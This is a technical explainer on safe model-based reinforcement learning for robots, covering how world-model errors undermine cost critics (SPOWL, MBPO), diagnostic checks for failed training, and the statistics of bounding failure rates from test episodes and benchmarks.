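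The planner first simulates several trajectories with the safe policy and averages their predicted rewards and costs. It then looks for action sequences that earn at least the average reward at no more than the average cost. These thresholds adapt as the policy improves, but a sequence that meets them can still exceed the cost limit. If the average predicted cost is 20, a sequence with a predicted cost of 18 qualifies even if the limit is much lower.

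SPOWL then compares the first action of the plan with the policy's action in the current state $z$. It executes the planned action only if

$$\hat Q(z,a_{\text{plan}})\ge\hat Q(z,\pi(z))\quad\text{and}\quad\hat Q_c(z,a_{\text{plan}})\le\hat Q_c(z,\pi(z)),$$

where $\hat Q$ and $\hat Q_c$ are the averages of several reward critics and several cost critics. For example, if the policy's action has an estimated reward of 50 and a cost of 0.3, SPOWL would accept a planned action with 55 and 0.2 but reject one with 60 and 0.4.

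Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations with high reward across a variety of tasks on SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark suite of simulated robots that have to avoid hazards. They also report better results than existing methods and significant improvements over methods that don't adapt.

The claim that model error does not affect the fallback is true only in a narrow sense. At the moment of decision, the policy needs just an encoding of the current observation and no prediction of the future. During training, however, the cost critic learns from targets of the form

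$$Q^c_t=c_t+\gamma_c\,\bar Q^c(\hat z'_t,\hat a'_t),$$

where $\hat z'_t$ is the next latent state that the model predicts and $\bar Q^c$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The policy's safety constraint also uses cost estimates at predicted latent states. A wrong prediction can therefore reach the policy through the critic.

The effect is probably smaller than in Dyna-style training on long rollouts, because SPOWL uses short segments of recorded data with real actions, rewards and costs. Training also pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the real one. The fallback may be nearly as reliable as Latyshev and colleagues suggest where data are plentiful, but the policy and the critics can have the same errors as the model in regions without data.

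Such a mistake can make SPOWL reject a safe fallback. Suppose the cart is on the wet floor, 1.2 m from the edge and moving at 2 m/s. The policy's action is to brake now, which would stop the cart 18 cm short of the edge. The planner's action is to keep going for another 0.3 s, which earns more reward but leaves only 0.6 m to stop. If the critics were trained on dry floors, they estimate zero cost for both actions. The planner's action has the higher estimated reward, so SPOWL executes it and the cart falls.

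The switch would be more cautious if it compared the cost critics' highest estimates instead of their averages, but only where the critics disagree. To test whether the fallback depends on the dynamics model, a developer could degrade the model during training and then run the safe policy without the planner. If the policy's real cost rose, the fallback would depend on the model.

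## Diagnosing failures and testing the policy before use

Uncertainty thresholds, cautious cost estimates and safety filters all depend on the world model having learned what is in its data. A training fault can prevent this even where data are plentiful, and the same fault can affect every network in an ensemble. The best-documented example of such a fault is in MBPO.

### Why MBPO stopped learning

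In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO on 6 tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both suites simulate robots with the same physics engine, and some of their tasks are close counterparts. On the Gym tasks, MBPO learned at least as well as SAC, which is MBPO without the synthetic data. But MBPO did no better than a random policy on 6 of the 15 DeepMind tasks by the paper's count, or 7 by the follow-up's. SAC made progress on those same tasks with the same settings.

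ALM, a Dyna-style algorithm with a different design, failed in the same way on six DeepMind tasks and learned well once its synthetic data were removed. But DreamerV3 does well on this suite, so synthetic data don't always cause failure there. The group also tried 174 combinations of settings on two of the tasks, in 441 training runs, and none gave a consistent improvement.

The follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, looked for the cause on humanoid-stand, a task in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used single-step rollouts from recorded states, so errors could not compound within a rollout. They also trained MBPO's ensemble on data collected by a successful SAC agent, which ruled out bad data from a bad policy as the cause. They found two faults.

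One problem was a mismatch of scale between the reward and the changes in the state variables. Each network predicts both, and training minimises one combined loss. Suppose a joint's speed changes by 10 units in a step and the reward is 0.5. Getting the speed change wrong by a tenth adds 1 to the squared error, while predicting a reward of zero adds only 0.25. With many state variables, the reward error hardly affects the total loss. On humanoid-stand, the predicted rewards clustered near zero, although the recorded rewards were well above it.

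The critic then learned mostly from those predicted rewards, because about 95% of each training batch was synthetic. If the real reward is 0.8 per step and the synthetic reward is zero, the batch average is 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate settles near 4 when the true value is 80. Rescaling the targets to similar ranges made the predicted rewards accurate, and the policy began to improve but still did worse than SAC.

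The other fault was that predicting the change in the state inflated the variance on this task, which made the synthetic states noisy. The remedy was to predict the next state directly. Neither this change nor the rescaling was enough alone. With both, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed, all with humanoid or four-legged robots, and did as well as before on the Gym tasks.

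The two remaining tasks use a hopping robot with a contact sensor, whose reading changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground. A normal distribution represents such changes poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired algorithm matched SAC on the standing task but still did not match it on the hopping task.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested whether uncertainty estimates would have detected the problem. M2AC keeps the half of the synthetic transitions with the least ensemble disagreement and lowers their rewards in proportion to that disagreement. MACURA can reject every transition. On humanoid-stand, both methods did no better than a random policy until the researchers repaired the model, after which both learned. A likely reason is that networks with the same fault can predict the same wrong reward, and a penalty only lowers a reward that is already too low.

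This part of the evidence comes from one task, using one-step versions of the two algorithms with little tuning. Some plots used to diagnose the faults come from a single training run. The evidence for the repair is stronger, with six runs on each task.

### What the same fault would do to a cost

All these experiments measured reward and had no cost or cost limit, so they don't show how often the fault makes a policy unsafe. But a world model that learns to predict cost through the same combined loss could fail in the same way.

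Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 in a tenth of its steps, so its true discounted cost is 10. If the model predicts zero cost everywhere and 95% of each batch is synthetic, the critic's estimate settles near 0.5. The policy would appear to be well below a cost limit of 5.

Vanishing predicted costs would be harder to notice than vanishing predicted rewards, which stop the policy from improving and so show up in the learning curve. If predicted costs vanish, the constraint stops having any effect, and the reward may even rise faster than it should. In a different experiment, Latyshev and colleagues trained several cost critics and found that using the lowest estimate in each target led to dangerous violations. Using the highest estimate made the solutions worse, and they settled on the average.

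Rescaling would probably help with rare costs too. If 0.02% of transitions have a cost of 1 and the rest have none, the standard deviation of the cost is about 0.014, so after rescaling a failure is about 70 units from the mean. Failing to predict it would then add a lot to the loss. However, a few recorded failures could dominate the batches they appear in. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not test the repair on costs.

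### Five checks, in order

A developer whose policy fails can use the two studies as a template. If the machine is dangerous, the developer should use a hand-built simulator, or at least recorded data, for the checks that require new training.

1. Train without synthetic data and leave everything else the same, including the number of updates. If the policy now learns, the fault lies in the synthetic data or in how training uses them. If it still fails, the developer should look at the base algorithm, the sensors and the definitions of reward and cost. Adding synthetic data back gradually shows how much the policy tolerates. On humanoid-stand, even a small share severely reduced the reward.

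2. Compare predicted with real reward, and predicted with real cost, separately from the state and from each other. Predictions near zero where the recorded values are high suggest a mismatch of scale. The cost needs a further comparison on recorded failures alone, because a model that never predicts a failure is right almost everywhere else.

3. Test the predictions over one step and then over as many steps as the training rollouts use. If one step is accurate and later steps are not, shorter rollouts may help. If one step is already poor, they won't, and the developer should check the prediction targets, the size of the networks and any variable that jumps.

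4. Compare the critic's estimates with the discounted totals from real runs. If the predicted rewards and costs are accurate but the critic is wrong, the problem is in the critic's training, for example in states whose values it never updates. An estimated cost near zero a few steps before a recorded failure is a particularly bad sign.

5. Replace the world model with the true simulator, where one exists. If the policy then learns, the model was the main problem. If it still fails, better predictions alone will not fix it. Any penalty for uncertainty also disappears in this test, which can expose a fault that the penalty was hiding.

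The separate comparison in the second check matters because a combined error can hide errors in the predicted reward. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil originally measured the model's error as a percentage of the size of the whole target, a vector containing both the next state and the reward. If the state part has size 100 and the reward is 1, always predicting zero reward adds only about 1% to this figure.

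The measure was still useful for the third check. The one-step error fell well below 25% on the Gym tasks but stayed above 25% on the DeepMind tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100% on the hopping tasks, which is worse than always predicting zero. These errors were on the model's training data, so shorter rollouts or more familiar states could not have removed them.

For the fourth check, comparing a critic's estimates with the range of possible totals can reveal that the critic is broken. Rewards in the DeepMind suite lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the true discounted total lies between 0 and 100. Some of MBPO's critics gave estimates of around −100 million. Layer normalisation kept the estimates within bounds, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC because the synthetic rewards remained wrong. The discounted total of a cost between 0 and 1 per step has the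 same range, so any estimate below 0 or above 100 is wrong whatever the policy does.

In the fifth check, exact predictions let MBPO learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but did not make it consistently better than SAC.

Any remedy must also be applied to the baseline algorithm. Resetting the policy and critic every 20,000 steps let MBPO beat SAC without resets on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but SAC with the same resets outperformed the reset MBPO on most tasks.

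### Comparing predictions with real runs

Even when a policy performs well in training, developers still need to test it without relying on its world model. The most direct test compares predicted and real cost for the same fixed policy. The developer records the model's prediction before each batch of real runs so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

Suppose the model predicts a failure in 1% of episodes, or 3 in 300. If the prediction is right, 9 or more failures in 300 episodes would occur less than 1% of the time, so 9 failures would be good evidence that the model underestimates the failure rate. Five or more would occur about 18% of the time, so 5 failures would be only weak evidence.

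Failures are rare, so near-failures provide much of the information. Two versions of the cart could each stop safely 300 times, one never closer than 30 cm to the edge and the other several times within 1 cm, and counting falls would not distinguish them. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting near misses separately from failures, using a declared threshold such as a minimum clearance. The developer should also compare each real margin with the predicted one, because a large gap reveals a model error even when the cart doesn't fall.

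Results from unfamiliar conditions need to be reported separately, because an average over all conditions depends on how often each one occurs. Wang and colleagues suggest four groups: normal operation, natural changes in conditions, rare hazards, and deliberate attacks. For the cart, these could be the usual dry floor, a heavier load, a patch of oil, and someone tampering with its position sensor. The cart can do the risky tests in front of a painted line instead of a real edge, provided the floor is the same.

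These runs can also test the uncertainty estimate. Wang and colleagues propose comparing uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with uncertainty just before a violation. If the estimate rises on a floor of a new colour but not on a wet floor, it is detecting novelty and missing the danger. A filter that uses this estimate would stop the cart unnecessarily on the new floor and fail to prevent a fall on the wet one.

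### Failures during training

An agent can behave unsafely during training and still end up with a safe policy, so training and the final policy need separate safety figures. Latyshev and colleagues report both, and the table shows their results after 5 million steps for a simulated robot that pushes a box past hazards. SafeDreamer is a safe version of the Dreamer family of algorithms. The last column is the average cost per training step multiplied by the number of steps.

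| | Final cost per episode | Average cost per training step | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 1.8 | 0.0103 | 51,500 |
| SafeDreamer | 7.3 | 0.0071 | 35,500 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 | 33.5 | 0.0123 | 61,500 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | 24.2 | 0.0276 | 138,000 |

SPOWL produced the safest final policy, but SafeDreamer incurred less safety cost during training. The first column matters more if the policy is trained in a simulator and then deployed. A robot that learns on the factory floor can cause accidents while it trains, so the last column, which counts them, matters more there.

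The table also shows that setting a stricter limit does not ensure that the policy meets it. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 ended at 33.5, far above that limit and no better than with a limit of 25. The differences between runs were large, so the stricter limit may not have made the final policy worse.

### What 300 clean episodes establish

Suppose a policy completes 300 test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate per episode is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability falls to 5%:

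$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099 .$$

A policy that fails more than about once in 100 episodes would therefore have been unlikely to pass. After $n$ episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

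| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

One failure raises the number of test episodes needed to bound the failure rate at 1% from 299 to 473. The developer has to choose the number of episodes in advance, because someone who keeps testing until 299 episodes in a row pass will eventually succeed.

Selecting a policy by its test result weakens the bound, as selecting by predicted cost does. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 63%, so the chosen policy needs a new test.

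The formula also requires independent episodes drawn from the same conditions. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating policies without access to their internals, meets this requirement in a simulator by drawing a new starting state and new noise for each episode. Physical trials are rarely as independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can share a setup, an operator or a long period of continuous running. If the cart makes 30 approaches on each of ten days, and humidity determines whether the floor is slippery that day, the test is closer to 10 independent trials than 300. With no failures in 10 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure probability is 26%.

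Even with independent episodes, the 1% bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 300 approaches were on wet floor, the bound for wet floor alone is 9.5%, and the 1% bound would not apply to a rainy month in which most approaches are wet. If no approaches were on wet floor, the test gives no bound for that condition.

A small failure rate per episode also adds up. At 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 episodes is 63%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes the same point about software agents that act without human approval: at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 actions lead to five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

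Showing that one policy is safer than another takes still more data. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials per policy by the usual statistical standards. By the same kind of calculation, distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 4,700 trials per policy.

### What current benchmarks count as unsafe

Most published results come from simulated benchmarks, where the designers decide which events incur a cost. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, the agent incurs a cost for touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe area or exceeding a speed limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster benchmark with similar costs, and adds costs for rising above a set height and for touching the ground with a restricted limb.

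Many of these costs are 0 or 1 per step, so they measure how long a violation lasts and not how bad it is. A robot that slightly exceeds the speed limit for 20 steps has a cost of 20, while one that moves at three times the limit for one step has a cost of 1. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that follow language instructions, reports the depth of the worst violation instead of a total over time. A developer would normally want both figures.

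The usual cost limit is also lenient. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost averages less than 25 over 128 test episodes. *SGPC* (2026) also uses 25 by default and adds tests with limits of 15 and 5. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, a robot could spend 24 steps of every episode in violation and still count as safe. A lenient limit makes sense for comparing algorithms, since a limit of zero might leave nothing to compare, but a policy that meets it isn't necessarily safe near a real edge.

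An average over 128 episodes can also understate the cost of rare disasters. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 3% of episodes and zero in the rest. Its expected cost is 30, which is above the limit, but there is a 46% chance that 128 episodes contain three or fewer disasters, in which case the policy passes. The simple formula for failure-free episodes does not apply to such an average, because a single unseen episode can change the average so much.

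Standard benchmarks are a limited test of epistemic uncertainty because they train and test the policy in the same task, with the same physics. If an algorithm collects its own data, that data usually covers the test conditions by the end of training. The result is then little evidence of how the policy would perform on a wet floor that was never in the data. A developer could test this directly by changing the friction after training or by removing a region from the training data, and would know exactly what the data lacked.

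Even under these favourable conditions, Tomilin and colleagues found that none of the seven safe learning algorithms they compared, with 500 million steps per run, was best across all tasks. Learning safe policies from camera images remained largely unsolved.

### Testing the decision as well as the prediction

In their October 2026 review of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues argue that accurate predictions, good plans, safe behaviour and reliable long-term operation each need separate evidence. A policy can still choose unsafe actions when the model's prediction error is low, and a simulation may show no collisions because the model omits a hazard.

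A proposed paired test links the world model's predictions to the choice of action. The developer starts from one state and evaluates each action in a fixed set, both in the world model and in an independent simulator or controlled testbed. The next table shows the results for the cart at 2 m/s on the wet floor, with a model that assumes dry-floor friction.

| Distance from the edge when braking starts | Margin in the model | Real margin | Model's verdict |
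|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.79 m | 0.18 m | Correctly safe |
| 0.8 m | 0.39 m | Falls | Wrongly safe |
| 0.5 m | 0.09 m | Falls | Wrongly safe |
| 0.3 m | Falls | Falls | Correctly unsafe |

The predicted stopping distance is wrong by 61 cm in every row, but the error changes the verdict in only two. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which plans count as feasible or which one ranks as safest.

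The paired test also gives the loss from trusting the model. Suppose braking at 0.5 m earns a reward of 10, braking at 1.2 m earns 8, and a fall subtracts 100. Braking at 0.5 m has the higher predicted reward, but it actually leads to a fall and is worth −90. The best available action is worth 8, so the loss is 98. A good score would not help if the planner never proposed a safe action, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking how often it does. The second simulator must not share the first model's mistake, because if both assume dry-floor friction, their results will match in every row.

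According to the review, a report should also include details that published results often leave out. It should define each hazard and its severity, explain how the developer established what really happened, and give the number of events along with the number of episodes, hours or contacts in which they could have occurred. It should also state how often a filter or a person intervened and how many tasks the robot completed, because a robot that always stops avoids collisions but isn't useful.

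Wang and colleagues recommend these protocols but do not claim that anyone has validated them as standards. None of the evaluation resources they examined combined tests of the model's internal state, its ranking of actions, physical harm, timely intervention and the ability to return to an earlier version.

The last item matters for Dyna-style training because every cycle produces a new model and a new policy. The review recommends freezing the complete system, including its filter and thresholds, before a test and setting the pass mark before anyone sees the results. The old and new versions then run through the same fixed cases, plus any hazards discovered since the last release. If the cart's developer trains for one more cycle after 300 clean episodes, those episodes apply only to the old policy, and the count for the new policy restarts at zero.
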